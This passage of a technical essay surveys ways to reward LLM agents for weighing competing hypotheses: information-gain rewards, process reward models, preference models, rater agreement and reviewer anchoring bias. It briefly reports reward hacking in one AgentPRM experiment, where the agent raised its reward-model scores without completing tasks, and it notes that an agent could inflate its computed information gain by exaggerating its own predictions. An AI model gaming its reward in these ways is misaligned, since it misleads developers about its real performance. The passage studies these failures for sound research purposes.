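The study doesn't show that both blocking and boosting a gene causes better diagnoses, so it doesn't by itself justify rewarding agents for testing in both directions. An agent that already suspects the right gene will test it more thoroughly. A scripted baseline that blocks and boosts every gene scored only 10% on diagnosis, which also counts against a simple causal reading.

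### Which step fails

To find the weak step, Gogleva and colleagues gave models pieces of past investigations. First they showed the models a single experiment, two candidate faults, the reading each fault predicted and the actual reading. When the result was decisive, six models always picked the right fault and DeepSeek V3 did so 97% of the time. Most models were also nearly perfect at deciding whether to keep or change an assigned hypothesis, but when the evidence supported the hypothesis, DeepSeek V3 kept it only 74% of the time.

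The models did much worse when the result was uninformative. In 43 cases, the two predictions differed by no more than 0.03, and the models had been told that noise of about 0.05 was common. The right answer was "undetermined", but models gave it only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the closer prediction. When they had a hypothesis to defend, they abandoned it because of noise in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. Rewarding models for changing their minds would reinforce this mistake.

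The researchers then gave every model the same 43 complete logs, 42 of them from Claude Opus 4.6. The first version included two candidate faults and predictions of the result each would produce in every experiment. The second version left out the predictions, and the third left out the candidates too. The last column gives each model's accuracy when it investigated the same networks itself.

| Model | Candidates and predictions (%) | Candidates only (%) | Log only (%) | Own investigation (%) |
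|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

Without the predictions, accuracy fell from 88–100% to 51–74%, where guessing would score about 50%. The same drop appeared with logs from Qwen 3.5. The researchers conclude that models can find and interpret decisive evidence but struggle to work out what each hypothesis predicts.

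I think that is broadly right, but one entry in the table doesn't fit. Qwen 3.5 named the fault unaided in 77% of cases, yet picked it from a list of two in only 53%. A model that can name the fault unaided should be able to pick it from two candidates at least as often, so the two-candidate question must also be measuring something else. The models had only 1,024 tokens for each answer, which isn't much for reconstructing a network of 20 genes. The second version also omitted the warning about noise.

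In the last two columns, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gained almost nothing from reading a ready-made log, but the other five models gained between 21 and 51 points. Some of that gain may come from having the evidence set out neatly in one prompt. The gain also suggests that weaker models had collected worse evidence. If so, teaching them to choose better tests could help.

The study didn't involve any training, so its lesson for feedback is an inference. Rewarding the choice of test may do little for an agent that can't say what its hypotheses predict, because it can run the right experiment and still misread the result. The reward should work better where the predictions are easy to make.

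### Training models to ask informative questions

Predictions are easy to make in 20 Questions. If the hypotheses are a horse and a trout, the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is yes for the horse and no for the trout. Two groups have used reinforcement learning to reward expected information gain in this game, and their methods differ mainly in where the predictions come from.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) takes the hypotheses from the model being trained. Its method, ASIG, has the model list possible targets that fit the game so far, then predict the answer to the new question for each of 15 of them. A question that splits the 15 almost evenly earns nearly 1 bit, while a guess at one of them earns about 0.35 bits. The model also gets 5 points for naming the target and loses 1 point for each question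 that doesn't name it.

The training more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on animals and plants, two categories not used in the training. The 14-billion-parameter version gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. On MediQ, a benchmark in which the model questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice question, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%.

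Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of the two rewards. The smaller model's behaviour suggests that much of the combined effect came from the outcome reward. After training, this model made specific guesses earlier in the game, which the information reward discourages while many answers remain possible.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test because it rewards only information. For each question, a separate model, GPT-5, estimates how likely the answer is to be "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each animal on a fixed list of 200. A program uses these estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain. The model in training, a small Gemma 4, reasons before it asks. After training, it solved more games than the untrained model in all four categories tested: animals,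 plants, celebrities and countries.

They also retrained a version of ASIG without its reward for winning. When that model asked questions without reasoning first, it did no better than the untrained model. This fits the suspicion about the outcome reward, though the base model was different.

Rewarding the expected gain mostly worked better than rewarding the gain from the answer that came back. On animals, the model solved 43.3% of games with the expected reward and 34.0% with the realised one. The expected reward also did better on plants and countries, but on celebrities the model solved 17.3% of games with it and 23.3% with the realised reward. The percentages imply 150 games per model and category, so gaps of this size could be partly due to chance.

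The choice of hypotheses mattered more. A model trained with a list of 100 mammals solved 16.7% of animal games, compared with 41.3% for one trained with 100 varied animals. Asking "Is it a mammal?" earns no reward when every listed animal is one, so training didn't teach the model to ask it. The mammal-trained model did worse even when the target was a mammal. Similarly, an agent trained only on hypotheses about locks and credentials might never learn to check the disk.

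To test this in medicine, Kriz and colleagues trained another model on 20 Questions with diseases as the targets. The model then questioned MediQ's simulated patients, and GPT-5 gave the final answer from the conversation, so any improvement had to come from the questions. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases that weren't on the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training. These gains are small, at four more correct cases out of 95 and five more out of 92.

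### When the best first test reveals nothing

A reward for immediate gain can fail to credit a useful test. Suppose the failed job could have run on any of three servers, each with its own log. Finding out which server it used doesn't make any cause more or less likely, so the expected gain is zero, but the agent needs that information to open the right log.

Kriz and colleagues built a puzzle on this pattern, with 32 diseases and 25 tests. One test shows which group of eight other tests will be informative for the current patient, but reveals nothing about the disease itself. They trained one small model on the gain from its next test alone, and another on that gain plus 0.9 times the gain from the test after it.

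The second model learned to start with the uninformative test. After one test, a program that applied Bayes' rule to the results could name the disease in 3.1% of the second model's cases and 5.2% of the first model's. After five tests, it could do so in 75.0% of the second model's cases and 30.2% of the first's. The researchers trained each model only once, and they designed the puzzle so that solving it required looking ahead. In 20 Questions, looking ahead brought only a tiny improvement, presumably because useful questions there seldom depend on a preliminary one.

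### A bonus for tests that separate diagnoses

Pathology has no fixed list of candidates like the 200 animals, and calculating an exact gain would require probabilities for every disease and test. Hua and colleagues use a rougher signal instead, adding a bonus of 0.1 to their position-weighted reward when the requested tests can tell the listed diagnoses apart.

The judge, a larger model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), returns 1 if the tests can do this and 0 if they can't. It returns −1 if the model has invented a test or asked for one that belongs to another department, such as a scan. The judge is also instructed to look for requests that are too vague, such as "molecular testing", which the trained model requested for the woman with the growth on her eyelid.

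The judge gives one verdict on the whole set of tests, so the bonus doesn't depend on how many tests there are or how much they reveal. A model that requests every test it can is likely to include a useful one. In one published case, a man with a history of liver cancer had a mass in the floor of his mouth. The trained model requested 14 antibody stains, two other stains and analysis of five genes. A penalty for each test would discourage such long requests.

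Hua and colleagues report that another judge, GPT-5, rated their models' requests appropriate more often than those of general-purpose models. But the same was true of a model they had trained only to imitate worked examples, without any bonus. They did not compare diagnoses with those of a version trained with the bonus removed, so the bonus's effect is unknown. Training took about 40 hours with the judge of tests and about 28 in a trial without it.

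### Grading predictions made before the test

If agents fail because they can't work out what their hypotheses predict, a developer could grade those predictions directly. Before opening the log, the agent would have to state how likely an authentication error is under each cause. EvoSCM already makes its agent record predictions before each experiment, and its score dropped sharply when hypotheses were written in free text, which is consistent with this explanation. But none of these studies has trained an agent on such grades, so whether doing so would help is untested.

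The grade has to apply to each hypothesis separately. Suppose one agent correctly puts the chance of a log error at 10% if the lock is at fault, 80% if the credential is and 10% if the deployment is, while another says 31% for all three. Both expect an error on 31% of nights, so a score for forecasting what the log will show can't separate them, even though the second agent's estimates imply that the log can't help tell the hypotheses apart. Forecasting and diagnosis also diverged in Gogleva and colleagues' results, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better than Opus 4.6 at forecasting how a network would respond to new experiments (92% against 85%) but worse at diagnosing the fault.

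Once engineers have established the cause, a developer can apply the Brier score to the prediction the agent made for that cause. The first agent's average penalty is 0.11 and the second's is 0.21. The developer can check only one of the three predictions each night, because nobody observes what the log would have contained if the lock had been the cause instead. Over many nights with different causes, the developer can check all three. A simulator like the one for the gene networks could grade every prediction at once.

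Like ReBel's consistency reward, a grade for predictions alone would favour tests with obvious results. Combining it with expected information gain would fix that, but if the program calculates the gain from the agent's own numbers, the agent can inflate it by exaggerating them. By claiming that the error appears in 0%, 100% and 0% of cases, the agent raises its apparent gain from 0.35 to 0.88 bits, while its average Brier penalty rises only from 0.11 to 0.13. The logarithmic score would penalise the false certainty much more heavily. Alternatively, the developer could calculate the gain from a separate model's predictions, as Kriz and colleagues do, and use the agent's predictions only for grading.

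## Turning human judgements of hypotheses into a training signal

Most of the rewards described so far need the true cause, exact likelihoods or a simulator. A developer who has none of these can ask an experienced engineer to read what the agent did and judge it. The developer can then turn the engineer's judgements into numbers and train a reward model on them.

### What a reviewer can mark

A reviewer can mark a missing alternative, hypotheses in the wrong order, confidence that the evidence doesn't support, a result the agent ignored, or a revision that the evidence justified. All five appear in the trace below. The last column uses the scale from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which gives +1 to a helpful step, 0 to a neutral or exploratory step, and −1 to a wrong or harmful step.

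| Step | What the agent does | Reviewer's mark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the lock (0.6), the credential (0.3) and "something else" (0.1) | Missing alternative: a deployment went out the evening before | 0 |
| 2 | Reads the login records and finds a refused login | Useful test | +1 |
| 3 | Writes that the lock is still the likeliest cause, at 0.6 | Ignored result | −1 |
| 4 | Returns to the refused login and changes the credential to 0.87, the lock to 0.10 and "something else" to 0.03 | Justified revision | +1 |
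| 5 | Reports the credential (0.99), then the deployment, then the lock | Unsupported confidence, since nothing new came in after step 4; wrong order, since the lock is likelier than the deployment | −1 |

If the credential really had expired, an outcome reward would give this trace full marks. The reviewer's comments give the developer much more information. The labels lose some of that detail, since step 5 has two different faults but gets a single −1.

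Fan and colleagues collected labels like these for 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. In failed runs, between 26% and 64% of the steps were correct, depending on the set of tasks. Successful runs also contained mistakes, in up to 14% of their steps. An outcome reward would treat all the steps in a run alike.

Averaging the labels can instead favor an agent that gives up early. The weakest model in the study had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks. In the table, the five labels average 0, but an agent that stopped after step 2 without naming a cause would average 0.5. A developer therefore still needs to reward finishing the task.

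The labelling rules also have to suit investigations. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose the agent had opened the database's own logs after step 3 because it still believed the lock explanation. Under a strict reading of the rules, that step would get −1 even though it could have shown the agent it was wrong. A developer can write different rules, and *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for marking agent traces with a user's own labels.

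### Labels on single steps

A model that learns to score single steps is called a process reward model. In the simplest version, the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the model outputs a probability, q. Training minimises

−[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)].

This is the logarithmic score again, so the model does best by predicting the share of reviewers who would approve of the step. The agent can then receive q as its reward for that step.

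The method comes from mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues defined a significant error as a step that is incorrect or that the model must revise to reach the right solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes annotators finding the first such error and counting every step from there on as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) scaled up human labelling to about 1.09 million step labels on 101,599 solutions, and accepted only labellers who agreed with its reference labels at least 75% of the time.

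Most later work has tried to avoid that expense. Math-Shepherd (2023) has a model continue from a given step several times and labels the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. These labels are noisy and depend on which model writes the continuations, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). A 2026 review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reports that automatic labels can still be worse than human ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor correct answers.

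Only some of these shortcuts work for competing hypotheses. Continuations have to be checked against a known answer, and a proof checker cannot determine whether an agent gave enough weight to a refused login.

### Step rewards for agents

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applies the continuation idea to agents that act in an environment. The method, AgentPRM, works in rounds:

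1. The agent attempts many tasks, and the program records whether each attempt succeeds.
2. For each action in each situation, the program averages the final rewards of all the attempts that passed through it.
3. A reward model learns to predict these averages, using the loss above with the average in place of y.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose actions that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to its previous version.

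If an agent finds the right cause in eight of the ten attempts where it reads the login records, that step gets a score of 0.8 without a human marking any step.

Choudhury tested the method on the household tasks of ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. When the agent proposed 16 responses at every turn and took the one the reward model rated highest, the success rate reached 91.0%.

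In one experiment with a reward model trained on only 10,000 attempts, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The agent had learned to get high scores from the reward model without completing the tasks. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together. The problem was visible in ALFWorld because the game records success, but a developer who relies on reviewers' marks because nobody knows the true cause has no such record.

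In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) use the same name for a method whose reward model learns to predict an action's promise and progress. Promise is the chance of eventual success after the action, and progress is the change in that chance since the previous action. If reading the login records raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, its promise is 0.8 and its progress is 0.3. They used the reward model to guide a 3-billion-parameter model, which generated several actions at each step and kept the best-rated ones. With the widest search, the guided model scored 76.0 on the shopping tasks of WebShop, compared with 54.5 when the reward model had learned only promise. On BabyAI, a set of simple navigation games, the scores were almost equal, at 89.8 and 89.1.

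Both methods label a step by whether it tends to lead to the right answer, which is different from whether it was reasonable. If an expired credential caused last night's failure, opening an old support ticket about credentials might lead to the right answer in nine attempts out of ten. That step would then score 0.9, more than reading the login records. A human reviewer could still mark the ticket as no evidence about last night's failure.

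### Choosing between two traces

Reviewers may find it easier to compare two traces than to label every step. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each trace a score, s, and sets the probability that a reviewer prefers trace A to trace B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If hypothesis A scores 2 and hypothesis B scores 1, the reviewer should prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model learns its scores by minimising −ln P, where P is the probability it gives to the choices reviewers made.

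Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so ranking one trace above another doesn't show that either is good. The training example also omits the reviewer's reason, so it is the same whether the reviewer prefers a trace because the agent considered the deployment, because it is shorter, or because it names the cause the reviewer already suspected.

Choudhury trained AgentPRM's reward model in two ways, on the average reward of each action and on pairs of actions whose average rewards clearly differed. The pairwise version did about as well, although it had less data because it could use only situations in which the agent had tried more than one action.

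### Ranking several lists

Suppose a reviewer reads three candidate lists for the same failed job and ranks them from best to worst. The Plackett–Luce model treats this as a series of choices. The reviewer first picks the best list from all three, then the better of the remaining two. For n lists in the order 1, 2, …, n, the probability is

P = Π e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sᵢ₊₁) + … + e^(sₙ)), for i = 1 to n.

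With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that list 1 comes first is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. The chance that list 2 then beats list 3 is 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.73. The order 1-2-3 therefore has a probability of about 0.49, and the reverse order only 0.02. With two lists, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

Ranking is efficient because ordering five lists settles ten pairs. But the model can go wrong when some of the lists are nearly identical. In the example, list 2 has a 24% chance of coming first. Adding an exact copy of list 1 would lower that to 15%, though a reviewer who prefers list 2 to list 1 would presumably prefer list 2 to the copy too. An agent that often produces the same list in different words would create many such cases.

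### When the scores are too close together

In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a reward model on graded explanations of why one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. For each pair of sentences, they assembled five explanations, ranging from very good to nonsense.

Regression trains the model to predict each explanation's grade and penalises the squared error. Bradley–Terry and RankNet learn from pairs of explanations, while ListNet learns from the whole set. ListNet uses Plackett–Luce to convert the grades into each explanation's probability of ranking first, does the same with the model's scores, and trains the model to make the two sets of probabilities match.

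The separation ratio in the table is the spread of the model's scores divided by the spread of the true grades. Rank correlation is 1 when the model's order matches the order of the true grades. The last column shows how long a language model took to learn from the rewards under PPO.

| Training method | Separation ratio | Rank correlation | PPO steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.089 | 0.51 | Never converged |
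| Bradley–Terry | 0.124 | 0.55 | 3,200 |
| RankNet | 0.341 | 0.68 | 1,800 |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.92 | 1,000 |

In one example, the first sentence is about a man playing guitar on stage, and the second is about a musician performing. The regression model scored a sensible explanation at 0.51 and a sentence about penguin migration at 0.48. ListNet scored them at 0.91 and 0.13.

Bailleux and colleagues explain that regression makes cautious predictions near the middle of the scale, while pairwise training ignores how much better one explanation is than another. PPO rewards a response for scoring higher than expected, so if the scores of good and bad responses differ by only 0.01, noise can hide the difference. After PPO training with ListNet rewards, 9% of the explanations contained errors, compared with 18% for Bradley–Terry and 34% for regression.

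A developer can easily run into this problem, but the formulas alone don't explain it. Squared error is lowest when the scores equal the grades, which would give a ratio of 1. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of a better and a worse explanation grows, so it should push the scores apart. RankNet uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry, summed over all the pairs in a set, so the difference between 0.124 and 0.341 must come from the choice of pairs or from the training. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the ratio tenfold without improving the order.

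The numbers also need checking. The paper reports the same regression and RankNet results for two base models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. ListNet's ratio is 0.920 in the RoBERTa comparison and 0.847 in the DeBERTa one, but another table gives 0.765 for RoBERTa with ListNet.

More importantly, people wrote only the best explanation in each set. The other four come from fixed templates, and the design sets their order. A reward model could do well by learning to recognise the templates. Real reviewers' rankings of candidate lists would be much noisier, and Bailleux and colleagues found that pairwise methods worked better with noisy human annotations.

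### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

These methods can only be as good as the reviewers' judgements, which may be wrong when nobody yet knows which hypothesis is true. Research ideas can be used to test those judgements, because a proposal to use a new method is partly a hypothesis that the method will work.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas that experts had rated in an earlier study and had other researchers carry them out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Each of the 43 researchers received a randomly assigned idea without being told its source, and they spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also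 didn't know the ideas' source, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Of the four, effectiveness is the closest to a judgement of whether a hypothesis is true. Raters scored the AI ideas 1.2 points higher than the human ideas on effectiveness before the experiments and 0.7 points lower afterwards, though with so few ideas the final difference could be due to chance. A developer who had used the early ratings as a reward would have trained a model to produce more ideas like the AI ones.

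The early ratings were also poor at identifying the better ideas within each group. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. These estimates are very uncertain. With 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.5, so the early ratings may have had some value that the study was too small to detect.

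The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop. Before the experiments, many of them assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, they also criticised missing baselines, poor metrics and high computing costs, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals. The two sets of scores therefore don't measure quite the same thing. The later scores also depend on who ran the experiments. *IdeaScientist* (2026) argues that, in general, the results of carrying out an idea reflect both its quality and the skill of the people implementing it.

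Engineers who diagnose failed jobs may be better judges than these reviewers, because they find out within days whether they were right and see similar failures again. We should not expect reviewers of new scientific hypotheses to be as accurate. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past experiments instead, so reviewers would not have to guess.

Replacing the experts with a language model wouldn't solve the problem. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers comparing pairs of research proposals and found that language models couldn't reliably reproduce the experts' choices. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three of the models matched the experts more than 60% of the time.

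### How far raters agree

If two reviewers often disagree about the same trace, a reward model trained on their marks will learn an average that matches neither reviewer's judgement. Agreement is easiest to reach when the question is narrow and the answer is known. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2024), two physicians checked 1,176 lists of up to ten diagnoses, which AI systems had produced from 392 published cases. The physicians knew each patient's final diagnosis and only had to decide whether it was on the list. They agreed on 88.8% of the lists, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75.

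The two physicians disagreed on about one list in nine, even though neither had to judge the order or the probabilities of the diagnoses. The published 95% interval for kappa, 0.46 to 0.99, is surprisingly wide for so many lists. GPT-4, a 2023 model, agreed with the physicians' final verdicts on 82.1% of the lists. It missed the diagnosis in 189 of the 825 lists where the physicians had found it, so training on its verdicts would have given a reward of zero to 23% of the successful lists.

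Judgements of reasoning are less consistent. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to search for information and answer questions, and uses a language model to label the steps. When a stronger language model checked the labels, the two models agreed well on answers but hardly better than chance on whether a piece of reasoning contributed useful new information.

| What the raters judged | Who the raters were | Cohen's kappa |
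|---|---|---|
| Whether a known diagnosis is on the list | Two physicians | 0.75 |
| Whether an agent's step helps, is neutral or harms | Two human experts | 0.77 |
| Whether an answer step is good | Two language models | 0.82 |
| Whether a search step is good | Two language models | 0.52 |
| Whether a reasoning step is good | Two language models | 0.12 |

The second row comes from Fan and colleagues, whose experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. That figure may overstate how well independent reviewers would agree, because the experts could consult labels from three language models on the more ambiguous tasks. The rows also come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in all three of its settings, with automated graders agreeing with people less about the process than about the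 outcome.

Reviewers may agree least on the marks an agent could learn the most from, which would make it hard to reward good reasoning about hypotheses. A developer can assign several reviewers to each trace, but that multiplies the cost.

### Separating the evidence from the conclusion

A reviewer who believes that a lock caused the failure may give a low mark to any trace in which the agent blames the credential. The mark then measures whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusion, but the developer wanted to know how well the agent weighed the evidence. A careful agent can reach the wrong conclusion because a refused login misled it, and a careless one can find the right cause through an old support ticket.

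Instructions can help by asking reviewers two separate questions, such as "Given what the agent had seen by this step, were its probabilities reasonable?" and "Which cause do you think is most likely?" Reviewers can then disagree with the agent about the cause without marking down its probabilities. The instructions should include an example of a wrong conclusion that deserves full marks for its reasoning, and require reviewers to cite something in the trace for every mark they take off. "Step 3 doesn't use the refused login" would count as a reason, but "it wasn't the credential" wouldn't.

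Reviewers may not judge qualities separately even when a form asks about them separately. The review form that Si and colleagues used after the experiments had different scores for soundness, effectiveness and excitement, with a written reason for each, yet the overall score was highly correlated with all of them. Good projects may be good in several ways, but reviewers may also have let one impression influence every answer. A developer can test for this by giving the same trace to many reviewers and comparing their first answer, the marks for reasoning, between those who share the agent's conclusion and those who don't. If those who share it give much higher marks, the instructions haven't worked.

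Reviewers may also need practice with a narrow question. *LitPivot* (2026) had two experts rate only whether each research idea was well grounded and well argued from the literature, not whether it would succeed. At first they agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After three rounds of discussion and clearer guidelines, which took about 140 minutes, alpha was 0.80. Both raters co-wrote the paper and had talked through their disagreements, so new reviewers with the same guidelines might agree less.

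The developer would train only on the answers to the first question, but the answers to the second are still worth keeping. Once engineers establish what caused the failure, the developer can use them to see which reviewers tend to be right and whether those reviewers' marks for reasoning deserve more weight.

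## Anchoring and confirmation bias when people rate ranked hypotheses

Reviewers can be asked to judge the agent's reasoning separately from its conclusion, but they normally read the agent's list first. In the failed-job case, an engineer sees the lock ranked first, with a probability of 0.6, before rating anything. The rating may then partly reflect how the list is presented rather than the evidence, and a reward model trained on it learns the effect of both.

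### Three effects and how to tell them apart

Position bias is a tendency to favour an item because of its place in a list. A reviewer with this bias would favour the top hypothesis even if a program had shuffled the list. Anchoring is a pull towards a value or ranking seen beforehand, in this case the agent's order and probabilities. A reviewer who would have given the lock hypothesis a probability of 0.4 unaided might settle on 0.5 after reading the agent's 0.6. Confirmation bias is a tendency to give more credit to a hypothesis the reviewer already suspected, wherever it appears in the list.

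On an ordinary list, all three can shift the rating in the same direction. If an engineer who has dealt with locks all week gives a high mark to a list that ranks the lock first at 0.6, any of the three could have raised the mark. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Effect | What the experimenter does | What reveals the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Shuffles the hypotheses and tells reviewers that the order is arbitrary | Hypotheses get higher marks in some places than in others |
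| Anchoring | Keeps the places fixed and swaps the probabilities | The marks follow the numbers |
| Confirmation bias | Records what each reviewer suspects before showing the list | The marks follow the suspicion, whatever the order and the numbers |

Suppose reviewers give the lock hypothesis an average mark of 7 out of 10 when it is listed first with 0.6 beside it. If the mark drops to 6 when the hypothesis moves to second place and keeps its 0.6, position accounts for one point. If the mark drops to 5 when the hypothesis stays first but its number changes to 0.3, the number accounts for two points. Reviewers need to know that the order is arbitrary. Otherwise they may read first place as the agent's opinion, which would again be anchoring.

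Confirmation bias is harder to identify, because a reviewer who suspects the lock may have a good reason. An experimenter could create that suspicion by having half the reviewers first work through an unrelated failure caused by a lock.

If the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, a reviewer who moves towards them may become more accurate. But the developer is paying for a second opinion, and a rating that repeats the agent's estimate adds no information to the training data, even when the reviewer had good reason to trust it.

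An anchor seems to pull estimates more strongly when people see it before the relevant information than when they see it afterwards. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 people recruited online made numerical estimates and saw an anchor at one of those two points. The distance from the estimate to the anchor, divided by the distance from the true value to the anchor, averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. A lower figure means a stronger pull. With a true value of 100 and an anchor of 40, those averages correspond to estimates of about 71 and 81. If people simply gave most weight to whatever they saw last, the later anchor would have pulled harder. The paper gives an effect size of 0.52, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

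### Physicians with a list of ten diagnoses

The closest evidence on ranked lists comes from medicine. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 16 short case histories and wrote down up to three diagnoses for each, with two minutes per case. Half of the physicians also saw an AI system's list of ten diagnoses for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of them.

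The list barely changed physicians' overall accuracy, which was 57.4% with it and 56.3% without it. When the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right in 84.1% of cases, against 72.7% for those who didn't. When all ten diagnoses were wrong, physicians who saw the list were right in 30.7% of cases, against 38.6% for those who didn't. These differences are in the expected directions and roughly cancel out, but neither is statistically significant.

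A second paper on the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), measured the list's influence more directly by counting how many of the physicians' diagnoses also appeared on the AI list. Physicians without the list often wrote down the same diagnoses, so the comparison between the groups matters more than either group's figure alone.

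| Diagnoses that matched the AI list (%) | Physicians with the list | Physicians without it |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 70.2 | 55.1 |
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| All ten diagnoses wrong | 56.1 | 39.9 |
| Interns | 79.3 | 52.5 |
| Residents | 69.9 | 54.6 |
| Attending physicians | 63.7 | 56.4 |
| Physicians who trusted the AI | 78.0 | 55.0 |
| Physicians who didn't | 60.8 | 55.2 |

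The third row is the most informative because every match in those cases was a wrong diagnosis, so the extra 16 points can't come from the list reminding physicians of the right answer. The gap also widened from 10 points for the diagnosis physicians put first on their own lists to 19 for the one they put third. Many of them apparently had a first idea of their own and took the rest from the AI. A reviewer of an agent's list might likewise think hard about the leading hypothesis and accept the others with little scrutiny.

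The effect looks strongest for interns and for physicians who trusted the system. For attending physicians and those who didn't trust the system, the difference was small and not statistically significant. However, the intern result compares only three people who had the list with two who didn't. The significance tests also treat 975 diagnoses as independent, although they came from only 22 people, so the results are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

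Most of the residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most of the interns said they looked at it soon after reading the case. That fits the finding that anchors influence people more when they see them early, but interns also know less medicine and have more reason to rely on a list.

The trial can't separate position bias from anchoring, because it didn't vary the order of the ten diagnoses and counted a match with the tenth the same as a match with the first.

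It also provides little evidence about confirmation bias. Harada and colleagues point out that a physician who already has a diagnosis in mind may accept only the suggestions that agree with it. In the eight cases where the right diagnosis was on the list, physicians who saw the list left that diagnosis out 15.9% of the time. This could be confirmation bias, but physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses 27.3% of the time, and some of those who saw the right diagnosis may just have found it unconvincing.

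### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Newer trials replace the list with advice from a language model, and some plant errors in that advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

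Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for the physicians' top diagnosis. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about twice as much, 28 points for diagnostic reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Not everyone read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

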